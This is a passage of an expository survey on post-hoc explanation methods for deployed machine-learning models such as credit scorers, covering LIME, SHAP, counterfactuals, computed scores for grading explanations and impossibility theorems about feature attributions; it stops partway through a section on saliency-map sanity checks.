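# Explaining deployed AI models: post-hoc methods for evaluation and monitoring, and whether computed transparency scores match what people need

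## What post-hoc explanations are and where deployed models need them

A post-hoc explanation is meant to show what drove a trained model's output, and a separate procedure produces it after training. For a model that estimates the chance that a borrower will default, the explanation might show that a missed payment raised an applicant's estimated risk more than anything else on the form. Developers and operators use such explanations to test a model before release, monitor it in service and repair it when it fails.

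The practice is common in finance. The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of the firms already using AI employed some explainability method. Among the same firms, 64% used Shapley values, which apply a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Yet 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the technologies they had, largely because many of the models came from outside suppliers, while 34% reported a complete understanding. The two regulators ran a new round of the survey until 31 July 2026, with results due by the end of the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

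### Why an accurate model can be opaque

Training searches for parameter values that reduce error on past examples, whether or not a person can read them. Gradient boosting, the most common model type in the Bank of England survey at 32% of use cases, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. One tree is easy to follow, but following several hundred at once for a single applicant is much harder. Neural networks are harder still. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes internal states made up of millions of interlinked variables. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that even a weighted sum becomes unreadable when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it.

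Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A complex model needs a simpler stand-in, which leaves something out. *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Toronto's Vector Institute (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), recommends avoiding this problem by building an interpretable model from the start wherever performance allows. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also has to be checked.

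### The main kinds of explanation

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a surrogate around a single case. Take a rejected loan application. The procedure makes thousands of altered copies by switching off random subsets of the features, runs each copy through the original model and records the scores. It then fits a linear model with only a few terms to those scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real application. The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the surrogate g that minimises

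L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how far g departs from the original model f, π weights the copies by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity. The result holds only near that one case, and only if a linear model is a fair approximation there. The choice of what to switch off matters too. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" defeats LIME, because no pattern of present and absent image patches can express an overall tint.

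LIME produces a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, is a family of feature attribution methods based on the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

Suppose a credit model predicts a default risk of 0.1 with no features, 0.4 with only A (a recent missed payment), 0.2 with only B (a short time in the current job), and 0.7 with both.

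| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The credits sum to 0.6, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.7. For n features, with v(S) as the score when the model has only the features in the set S, the credit to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

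where the sum runs over every set S that lacks i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley credits meet three conditions. First, the credits and the starting value must sum to the model's output. Second, a feature absent from the input must get zero credit. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its credit must not fall.

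Despite these attractive properties, the two credits in the example do not show how the features interact. A alone adds 0.3 and B alone adds 0.1, so 0.2 of the rise appears only when both are present, and the rule splits that 0.2 evenly. A different model, scoring 0.5 with A alone and 0.3 with B alone, would get the same credits of 0.4 and 0.2 without any interaction. Most models also cannot run with features missing, so to score a case that "has only A", SHAP averages the model's output over plausible values of the missing features. In practice it often treats the features as independent, which income and job tenure are not. Twenty features make more than a million subsets, so most implementations estimate the credits instead of evaluating every subset.

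Gradient methods need less computation for neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input feature changes, and it is computed with the same procedure used to train the network. When the input is an image, the attribution becomes a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. A large gradient may mean little to the person looking at it. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They note that a gradient describes the model's response to an infinitesimal change, which may not be possible in practice. Some related methods, such as DeepLIFT, avoid infinitesimal changes by comparing the input with a reference input and dividing the difference in output among the input features.

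A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input for which the model would have given a different output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, though the smallest change may not be the most helpful one. An applicant cannot become younger, and may find it easier to clear a debt than to raise their income by half. Several different counterfactuals can therefore be more useful than the single closest one. Counterfactuals don't require disclosing the model's internals, and they suit an applicant who wants to know what to do next. Finding feasible changes is hard, and Bhatt and colleagues report that many techniques make crude approximations or return the nearest training example with the opposite outcome.

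### One credit model, three jobs

Before release, developers usually test a model's accuracy on held-out data, meaning past cases they kept back from training, but a bad model can pass this test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% held-out accuracy. The explanation method LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from message headers. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy could not reveal the problem. A bank's credit model might similarly rely on a field that staff fill in only after a borrower has fallen behind, which would be highly predictive in past records but empty when someone applies for a loan.

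The main readers at this stage are the engineers who built the model and then, in a bank, the internal risk and legal teams who must approve it. US supervisors allow for explanations here but do not require them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, states that validation should generally come before first use and lists "interpretability measures" among the ways to assess whether a model's design is sound. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

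Once the model is in service, the bank can check whether it still works by comparing its scores with what borrowers went on to do, but those outcomes take time to emerge. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. Fraud can surface sooner, depending on what counts as confirmation. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real card-fraud system, 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. For some credit decisions, the bank never observes the outcome, because an applicant whom the model rejects gets no loan to repay. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026)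 treats this as a separate problem from delay, since it makes the observed outcomes a biased sample.

The applicants also change over time. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it processes once deployed. Engineers can measure this shift in the inputs straight away, but they cannot see as easily whether it matters. One data scientist in the study by Bhatt and colleagues could compute how far each feature was drifting, but wanted to cross-reference that with the features that were "impacting the model a lot". Feature attributions identify those features, and a change in attributions over time, called attribution drift, can serve as an alarm. But a fixed model's attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they will not change if a recession makes the same applicants with the same forms more likely to default.

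Loan officers also read explanations during this period, one application at a time, to decide whether to follow the score or override it.

Maintenance begins when something has gone wrong, say a cluster of defaults among applicants the model rated as safe. Engineers then need to find the cause and choose a repair. If the explanations for these cases all attribute the ratings mainly to one field, engineers can investigate that field, and the remedy may be to drop it or change the training data. The Federal Reserve guidance lists overlays (manual corrections to the output), adjustment and redevelopment as the options for a model that no longer performs well. After a repair, someone has to check the explanations again, because the old ones describe the model before the repair. Staff who handle complaints can also use explanations, because they must give customers reasons.

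### Faithful, plausible, useful

Three qualities of an explanation are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Human relevance is how much it helps a particular person do a particular task.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical case in which explanations are useful but unrelated to how the model reached its output. A system classifies text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when the classification is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions improve. The case is extreme, since a system that could detect its own errors could simply report them, but any correlation between how plausible the explanations look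 and how often the model is right will improve users' performance.

So good performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Their approval does not show it either, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness.

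A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, list manipulations that keep race or gender out of an explanation even though the model relies on it, and image methods whose heatmaps trace the edges of objects regardless of the model being explained. A heatmap that outlines the dog in a photograph looks right, so a viewer who expected the model to rely on the dog will be reassured.

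A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful either. An attribution that accurately identifies the age of an applicant's oldest account as the main factor in a decision may help an engineer spot a data error, but the applicant can do nothing with it. University of York guidance by Ward, in *Interpretability evaluation*, therefore calls for separate checks on whether explanations suit the people who receive them and whether they match how the model actually works.

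"Transparency" can likewise mean either that people understand a model or that its developer has published documents about it. The definition in Bhatt and colleagues covers both, from feature-level explanations to code releases and records of the training procedure. Documents can help a reader understand a model, but a bank could publish its model's code, data sources and a long validation file and still leave its loan officers unable to predict any of the model's scores. A transparency measure is a stated procedure for grading how well the people who need to understand a system can do so, which a count of published documents does not show.

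### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the standard classification of ways to test an explanation. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. For example, loan officers review applications with and without explanations, and the experimenter counts the bad scores they catch. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. In forward simulation, for example, lay participants learn from a model's explanations and then predict its outputs. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. A computer calculates a score, perhaps from how much the model's output changes after deleting the features the explanation rates most important, or from a crude measure such as the depth of a decision tree.

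Computed scores are popular because a machine can grade thousands of explanations overnight, while a trial with loan officers needs recruitment, pay and often ethics approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these scores were most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the kind of model being used. They also accepted them for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They left open the problem of which scores suit which real applications. They suggested building a large table of tasks against methods, with measured performance in every cell, but conceded that each cell would be expensive to fill.

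Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployed uses of explanations, and in all eight the organisation compared methods by a computed criterion. For the three uses whose readers were loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, the criterion was completeness, which means that the credits add up to the output. The credits in the Shapley example do add up, but this doesn't show whether a loan officer would make a better decision after reading them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, still describe the link between an explanation's accuracy and human understanding as largely untested. It is unclear when a computed score can replace tests with people, and the answer could differ between an engineer looking for a leaked field and a loan officer deciding on one application.

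## How a computer scores an explanation

A computed score is a number calculated from an explanation, usually along with the model and some data. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found more than 400 such scores in 362 publications, but most are variations on a few calculations. In the formulas below, f is the model, x is an input with n features, φᵢ is the credit an explanation gives to feature i, and x∖S is a copy of x without the features in the set S.

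### Deletion and insertion curves

If an explanation has picked out the features behind a prediction, removing those features should change the prediction quickly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into the deletion score:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to the explanation.
2. Remove the top feature, run the model again and record the output.
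3. Remove the next feature as well, and carry on until none are left.
4. Plot the outputs and measure the area under the curve.

If xₖ is the input without its k top-ranked features, the area is

D = Σ [ f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁) ] / 2

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. A steep early drop makes the area small, so lower is better. *RISE* plots the output against the fraction of pixels removed, which divides the area by n and leaves the order of the explanations unchanged. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) mentions an image whose classification flips after the loss of about 4% of its pixels, and extends the test to models that predict a quantity instead of a class.

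The insertion score starts with all features removed and restores them from most to least important, so a larger area is better. Roughly, deletion tests whether the highlighted features were necessary for the model's output, and insertion tests whether they were enough to produce it.

Both scores assume that removing a feature cancels its contribution and does nothing else. But most models need a value for every feature, so removing one means replacing its value, and someone has to choose the replacement. For example, the model f = 0.5a + 0.4b outputs 0.9 when a and b are both 1. One explanation ranks a first and another ranks b first.

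| Removed features become | Ranked first | Output after 0, 1 and 2 removals | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for both | a | 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 0.85 |
| 0 for both | b | 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.95 |
| averages: 0.8 for a, 0.2 for b | a | 0.9, 0.8, 0.48 | 1.49 |
| averages: 0.8 for a, 0.2 for b | b | 0.9, 0.58, 0.48 | 1.27 |

The explanation that ranks a first scores better than the other with zeros but worse with averages, although the model, the case and both explanations are the same. This happens because a is close to its average and b is not, so replacing a with its average lowers the output by only 0.1, while replacing b with its average lowers it by 0.32.

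Both verdicts are correct because they depend on different comparisons. Feature a matters more compared with a case that has neither feature, and b matters more compared with a typical case. SHAP usually compares with the average, and for this model it would credit a with 0.1 and b with 0.32. A correctly computed SHAP explanation would therefore score worse than one that ranks a first in a deletion test that replaces removed features with zeros.

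For images, Petsiuk and colleagues use a different replacement for each score. In the deletion test, they paint over pixels with a constant colour rather than blur them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. In the insertion test, they start from a blurred image, because restoring pixels on a plain canvas creates sharp edges that act as false evidence. For example, an oval patch on a plain background may lead the classifier to predict "balloon". *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary picture far from it. The paper also reports that spread-out maps do better on insertion and sharp ones on deletion.

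Both scores use only the order of the features in the explanation. Credits of 0.9 and 0.1 get the same scores as credits of 0.51 and 0.49, though a loan officer would read the two very differently.

### Unnatural inputs and duplicate information

Deletion can create inputs that never occur. Suppose a tester sets a loan applicant's income to 0 but leaves a large monthly mortgage payment in place. Hardly any applicants in the training data looked like this, so training did little to determine what the model should output. If the output changes, it may be because income mattered or just because the input is now strange. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* that an explanation method could exploit this by choosing features whose removal produces the worst artefacts.

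*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) describes ways to make inputs with missing parts more natural, such as drawing replacement values from real data or having a generative network fill the gap. But a network that can reconstruct the missing part from its surroundings may restore the information that the test was meant to remove. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class.

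Correlated features cause a separate problem. Suppose a is the bank's own record of a missed payment, b is a credit bureau's record of the same missed payment, and c is a short time in the current job. The model responds if either record shows the missed payment:

f = 0.8 × max(a, b) + 0.1c

With all three features at 1, the output is 0.9. Setting a to 0 changes nothing, because b still shows the missed payment. The ranking a, b, c has a deletion area of 1.45, the best possible. The ranking a, c, b has an area of 2.15, and c, a, b has 2.05. An explanation that ranks one of the two records last therefore scores better if c, the weakest feature, is ranked first instead of second.

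### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around unnatural inputs in 2019. Their method, remove-and-retrain, trains a new model on the altered data so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. The tester explains every case in the dataset, removes the top k% of features from each one, trains a fresh model on what remains and measures the loss of accuracy:

R = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the retrained model

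An explanation scores higher if removing its top-ranked features causes a larger drop in the model's accuracy, provided that the drop exceeds the one from removing the same number of features at random. A variant of this test keeps only the top features and measures how much accuracy remains.

The method assumes that the features whose removal most reduces a retrained model's accuracy are those the original model used. Nauta and colleagues object that retraining no longer tests the original model. If the bank deletes its own record of missed payments, the new model can learn from the credit bureau's record instead, and accuracy will hardly fall even if the original model relied entirely on the bank's record. Remove-and-retrain also averages over a whole dataset, so it can help a developer choose between explanation methods, but a loan officer cannot use it to judge the explanation for a single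 application.

### Faithfulness correlation and related checks

Deletion follows the explanation's own ranking. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features instead, and compares the drop in output with the total credit of the features removed:

C = correlation, over many random sets S, between Σ φᵢ (for i in S) and f(x) − f(x∖S)

A value of 1 means that the drops rise in perfect proportion to the credits. The simplest version removes one feature at a time, and it can give a very misleading score when features contain duplicate information. In the missed-payment model, with zeros as replacements, the Shapley credits are 0.4 for each record and 0.1 for job tenure. Removing either record alone does not change the output, while removing job tenure lowers it by 0.1. The correlation is therefore −1, the worst possible score, even though the explanation describes the model reasonably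 well.

Testing sets of two or more features would show that the records matter jointly, but the formula still treats the effect of a set as the sum of its features' contributions. When features interact, no list of credits can match the drop for every set.

A related score, infidelity, measures the size of the errors as well as their pattern. It applies random changes δ to the input, treats each φᵢ as a rate of change, and averages the squared gap between the predicted and actual change in output:

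I = average over δ of [ Σ δᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − δ) ) ]²

Completeness is much easier to satisfy because it only requires the credits to add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. In the earlier example, a missed payment received 0.4 and a short job tenure received 0.2. Giving all 0.6 to job tenure would also satisfy completeness.

None of these scores uses the changes a reader has in mind. A loan officer may want to know what would happen if the applicant paid off one particular debt, and a high average over random sets is weak evidence about that change.

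Surrogate models such as LIME's have a score of their own, often called fidelity, which is the share of cases where the surrogate g and the original model give the same answer:

F = (number of cases with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of cases)

Two models that give the same outputs may do so for different reasons. Nauta and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for any classifier, someone can build another with identical outputs but arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps.

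The parameter randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, scrambles the model's learned parameters and runs the explanation method again on the same input. If the two explanations are very similar, the method is not responding to what the model learned. A large change does not prove that the original explanation was right, so the test is only useful for ruling methods out.

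### Overlap with a known region

The most common approach in the literature, with 119 of the 362 publications, is to compare an explanation with an answer key. For an image, the key may be a box that a person has drawn around the object. The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest point falls inside the box:

P = hits / (hits + misses)

Other versions use more of the map. Intersection over union takes the highlighted region E and the key region K and computes

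IoU = (area shared by E and K) / (area covered by E or K)

and a third version measures the share of total credit that lies inside K. In all three, higher is better.

These scores assume that the model relied on the region marked in the key, which is often what a tester needs to find out. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road beneath it, where a map that correctly highlights the road scores worse for doing so. A faithful explanation of the text classifier in the LIME study that relied on the word "Posting" would also score badly, because no annotator would mark that word as evidence of atheism, while a misleading explanation could score well. Dembinsky and colleagues add that highlighting the centre of every image can do well on this kind of test, presumably because photographers tend to put the object there.

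Scoring an explanation against a key drawn by people therefore measures plausibility. Of the 119 publications, 69 use this kind of key. The other 50 build artificial data in which the right answer follows from a rule the researchers wrote, such as pictures of flowers whose classes differ only in the colour of one part. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness, as long as the model learned the rule. Near-perfect accuracy is some evidence that it did, though it may instead have learned a shortcut the researchers overlooked.

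The annotator who drew the answer key is also not the person who will read the explanation. An engineer looking for a fault in the model benefits most when the explanation differs from what a sensible annotator would have marked.

### Stability and complexity

Stability scores test whether nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. Write e(x) for the explanation of x, and let x′ be any input within a small distance of x. One common score is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

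L = max over x′ of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the bars measure distance and lower is better. Another, called sensitivity, drops the denominator and reports the largest change on its own. A separate check, consistency, explains the same input several times, which matters for methods like LIME that rely on random samples.

Stability scores rely on the assumption that the model treats x and x′ alike. If a bank's model has a sharp cut-off at an income of £30,000, the explanations for £29,900 and £30,100 ought to differ, and a score that penalises the difference penalises accuracy. Testers can reduce this problem by first checking that the model's output is the same for both inputs. They still need another score, because a method that returns the same explanation for every input is perfectly stable.

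Numerical distance is also a poor guide to what a reader would notice. If two credits change from 0.30 and 0.29 to 0.29 and 0.30, the distance is only about 0.014, but the main reason for the decision changes. A change from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.40 and 0.10 is about seven times as large but does not change the order of the reasons.

Complexity scores measure how much there is to read. For a decision tree this may be its depth or its number of leaves, and for an attribution it may be the number of features whose credit exceeds some threshold. Entropy avoids choosing a threshold. It converts the credits into shares, pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|, and computes

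H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is 0 when one feature has all the credit and 1 when two features split it evenly. The credits of 0.4 and 0.2 give an H of 0.92. Some researchers instead compress the heatmap and record the file size in bytes.

All of these scores treat shorter explanations as easier to understand. That is often reasonable, but the scores do not account for what the features mean. An explanation with one obscure statistical index scores as simpler than one that lists income, debt and missed payments, even though most applicants would find the list much easier to follow. An explanation may also be short because it leaves out something that drove the decision.

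### Scores for counterfactuals

A counterfactual x′ is a changed input, so most of its scores are distances. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, give standard definitions:

- Validity: the model assigns x′ to the desired class. For a whole method, this becomes the share of attempts that succeed.
- Sparsity: the number of features that differ, Σ 1(xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ), where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, lower is better.
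- Proximity: the total size of the changes, Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. Lower is better.
- Closeness to the training data: the average distance from x′ to its k nearest training examples, (1/k) Σ ‖x′ − x₍ⱼ₎‖, with k = 5 in their study. Lower is better.

The method in their study found a valid counterfactual for fewer than half of the test cases in each of three datasets: 755 of 1,625 for mushrooms, 211 of 423 for obesity and 25 of 60 for heart disease. Closeness guards against absurd suggestions, such as becoming a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, assuming the training data covers the realistic cases.

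Sparsity and proximity can rank counterfactuals differently, and proximity depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose a bank scales each feature to run from −1 to 1, and its data has incomes from £0 to £100,000 and debts from £0 to £60,000. One counterfactual raises an applicant's income by £15,000, a distance of 0.3. Another raises income by £5,000 and cuts debt by £3,000, a distance of 0.2. The income-only version scores better on sparsity, but the mixed version scores better on proximity. If the bank adds a single applicant who earns £1 million, distances in income shrink to a tenth of what they were, and the totals become 0.03 and 0.11. The income-only version now scores better on both measures, though neither suggestion has become easier to carry out.

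Liedeker and colleagues also compute four less common scores. Diversity measures how unrelated the changed features are by averaging 1 minus the normalised mutual information of each pair. (Elsewhere the word usually refers to differences among several counterfactuals for the same case.) The oracle score multiplies the model's probability for the desired class by that of a second, independently trained model. The trust score divides the distance from x′ to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. Completeness is the share of the five most important features' total SHAP credit that belongs to features the counterfactual changes. It is largely unrelated to the completeness of an attribution.

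Many methods for generating counterfactuals search directly for small distances, as the original proposal by Wachter and colleagues did, so a good proximity score may show little more than that the search worked. None of these distances reflects that the same change may take one applicant an afternoon and another two years. An actionability score partly addresses this by counting the counterfactuals that obey stated limits, such as not changing age, but someone has to know the applicant's limits first.

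### How reviewers group the scores

Two large reviews have tried to organize this literature. Nauta and colleagues examined 361 papers published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and sorted 29 evaluation methods under twelve properties of a good explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues read 866 papers in full, kept the 362 that proposed a new score or a variant of one, and merged the scores into 41 groups under seven properties. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

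| Question about the explanation | Twelve-property scheme | Seven-property scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it match how the model works? | correctness, completeness | fidelity |
| Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | continuity | continuity |
| Does the same input always get the same one? | consistency | consistency |
| Is it short, with understandable parts? | compactness, covariate complexity | parsimony |
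| Does it fit people's expectations and differ between outcomes? | coherence, contrastivity | plausibility |
| How is it laid out, how certain is it, and can the user adjust it? | composition, confidence, controllability | none |
| Does it meet this user's needs? | context | none |
| Is it available for every input, and at what cost? | none | coverage, efficiency |

Faithfulness, which the newer review calls fidelity, gets the most attention, with 18 of the 41 groups targeting it directly, compared with 12 for plausibility. These 18 ways of measuring it do not necessarily agree. Few scores have an accepted threshold for "good", so Dembinsky and colleagues suggest at least comparing each result with the score of a random explanation.

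They also sort the groups by how much a test interferes with the model. In 33 of the 41, the tester examines the explanation, observes the model or changes its inputs, all of which an operator can do with a deployed model. The other eight require altering or retraining the model, or building special data or models. Remove-and-retrain and parameter randomisation are among these eight, so they can help an operator choose a method but not assess a particular explanation in use.

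Researchers have evaluated explanations less thoroughly than the list of scores would suggest. Nauta and colleagues found that among 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 33% offered only hand-picked examples, 58% reported some quantitative evaluation, and 22% ran a study with users. Of the papers with quantitative results, 73 papers measured just one of the twelve properties, most often coherence, which is another name for plausibility.

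Context is the property closest to human relevance, but Nauta and colleagues list only two computed methods for it. One estimates how much effort it would take to act on a counterfactual. The other is a simulated user study, in which a program stands in for the user on artificial data. Dembinsky and colleagues leave context out of their scheme because they consider it too subjective to measure by proxy. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) similarly saw no way to estimate users' satisfaction without asking them. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, they built a filter that withholds a prediction when its explanation is poor, and therefore trained it on human judgements as well as computed faithfulness and stability.

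## Theorems and computer tests of attributions and their scores

Researchers can find many faults in attributions, and in the scores used to grade them, without recruiting participants. They can prove some faults mathematically and find others by scrambling a model's weights or scoring an explanation made of random numbers.

### Predicting a change from an attribution

Suppose a SHAP explanation credits an applicant's income of £30,000 with adding 0.1 to their predicted default risk. A loan officer may conclude that a slightly higher income would have lowered the risk. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that such inferences can be no better than random guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for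 the applicant and its average output over a comparison group. Linearity means that when one model is the sum of two others, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in those two models. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one.

The theorem also assumes a "moderately rich" set of possible models, which means roughly that a model can bend in one place without bending elsewhere. Neural networks and boosted trees can easily do this. The table gives the risk predicted by three such models whose only feature is income. The comparison group has one applicant at each of the incomes except £30,000.

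| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £20,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| £35,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| £50,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| £65,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average over the comparison group | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Credit to income | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

With one feature, completeness requires the credit to be the applicant's score minus the average. Models A and B therefore get the same explanation, but a £5,000 raise lowers the risk in A and increases it in B. Model C matches A at every income up to £35,000, yet its credit has the opposite sign because it scores much richer applicants differently.

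Any rule that turns the credit into an answer to "would a £5,000 raise lower the risk?" receives +0.1 for both A and B, so it must answer yes with the same probability p for both. It is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always sum to 1, as they would if the answer were chosen by a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to models with many features and to other common tasks, such as detecting that a model relies on a spurious feature or advising someone how to get a different decision.

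This worst-case result shows that such models exist, but not that a bank's training procedure will produce one. Default risk usually falls as income rises, so an officer who interprets the credit assigned to income in the natural way will often be right. But the officer is then relying on knowledge of lending, and could have given the same answer without the explanation.

The theorem does not cover simpler models. If risk is a straight-line function of income, the credit equals the slope times the applicant's distance from the average income. The comparison group averages £42,500, £12,500 more than the applicant earns, so a credit of +0.1 implies a slope of −0.008 per £1,000. A £5,000 raise would then lower the risk by 0.04. The theorem also does not cover a plain gradient's predictions for very small changes. A plain gradient is not complete, and it is by definition the model's response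 to such changes, though it may still be badly wrong about a £5,000 raise.

The most general solution is to query the model directly, for example by entering £35,000 and reading the output. When the question covers many possible changes, such as every affordable combination of income and debt, a computer can try a random sample. If 5% of the changes would raise the risk, 100 random trials will miss all of them only about 0.6% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is precisely defined, repeated queries can outperform much more complex attribution methods. This doesn't help an engineer looking for a fault nobody has thought of yet, who wouldn't know what to query.

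### Correlated features and retrained models

Banks retrain their models, and two equally accurate versions can rely on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each version, be the same for all versions, and order every pair of features. When two features carry much the same information, training can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and second for the other. The only way to keep the ranking the same for both is to declare a tie, which leaves that pair unordered. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified the theorem.

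Gradient boosting makes the problem worse. Whichever feature the first tree uses absorbs most of the signal the two features share, leaving less for the other. In the idealised version of boosting that Caraker and colleagues analyse, the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.8, in the range they consider typical for income and the debt ratio in lending data, the ratio of importances is about 2.8. Retraining with a different random seed can reverse which feature is favoured. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

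This doesn't make SHAP wrong about any particular model. But after a routine retraining, a customer could get a different main reason for the same refusal, and an operator who monitors attribution drift could mistake the effect of retraining for a change in the applicants. The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their SHAP values, which reduces reversals to below 1% and reports interchangeable features as tied. However, the averaged values describe the whole set of models rather than the one that made the decision.

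The earlier theorem by Bilodeau's group limits what a reader can infer from an attribution method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues incorrectly summarise it as a proof that no method can satisfy both, though SHAP does.

A simpler remedy is to assign one attribution to a whole group of correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions of a single correlated group, and gives a positive result for grouped attributions. In the earlier example, where two records show the same missed payment, the explanation would list "missed payment" once. That would suit the applicant, but an engineer who needs to know which record is faulty would have to find out another way.

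Stability can conflict with usefulness even with only one model and one feature. Suppose a lender's model approves requests of up to £10,000 and, because large loans are secured on a house, also approves those of £20,000 or more. Applicants can change their request by at most £6,000. Someone who asks for £12,000 can succeed only by asking for less, and someone who asks for £18,000 only by asking for more. At £15,000 either would work. An attribution that always points in a helpful direction must be negative at £12,000, positive at £18,000 and never zero in between, so it has to jump somewhere, which would worsen its stability score.

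### Scrambling the model

An edge detector outlines the contents of a photograph without using a classifier, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this comparison to show why a plausible map proves little, and tested whether popular saliency methods do better than an edge detector. In the parameter randomisation test, they scrambled a network's weights layer by layer, from the output backwards. They tested Inception v3, a large image classifier, and small networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

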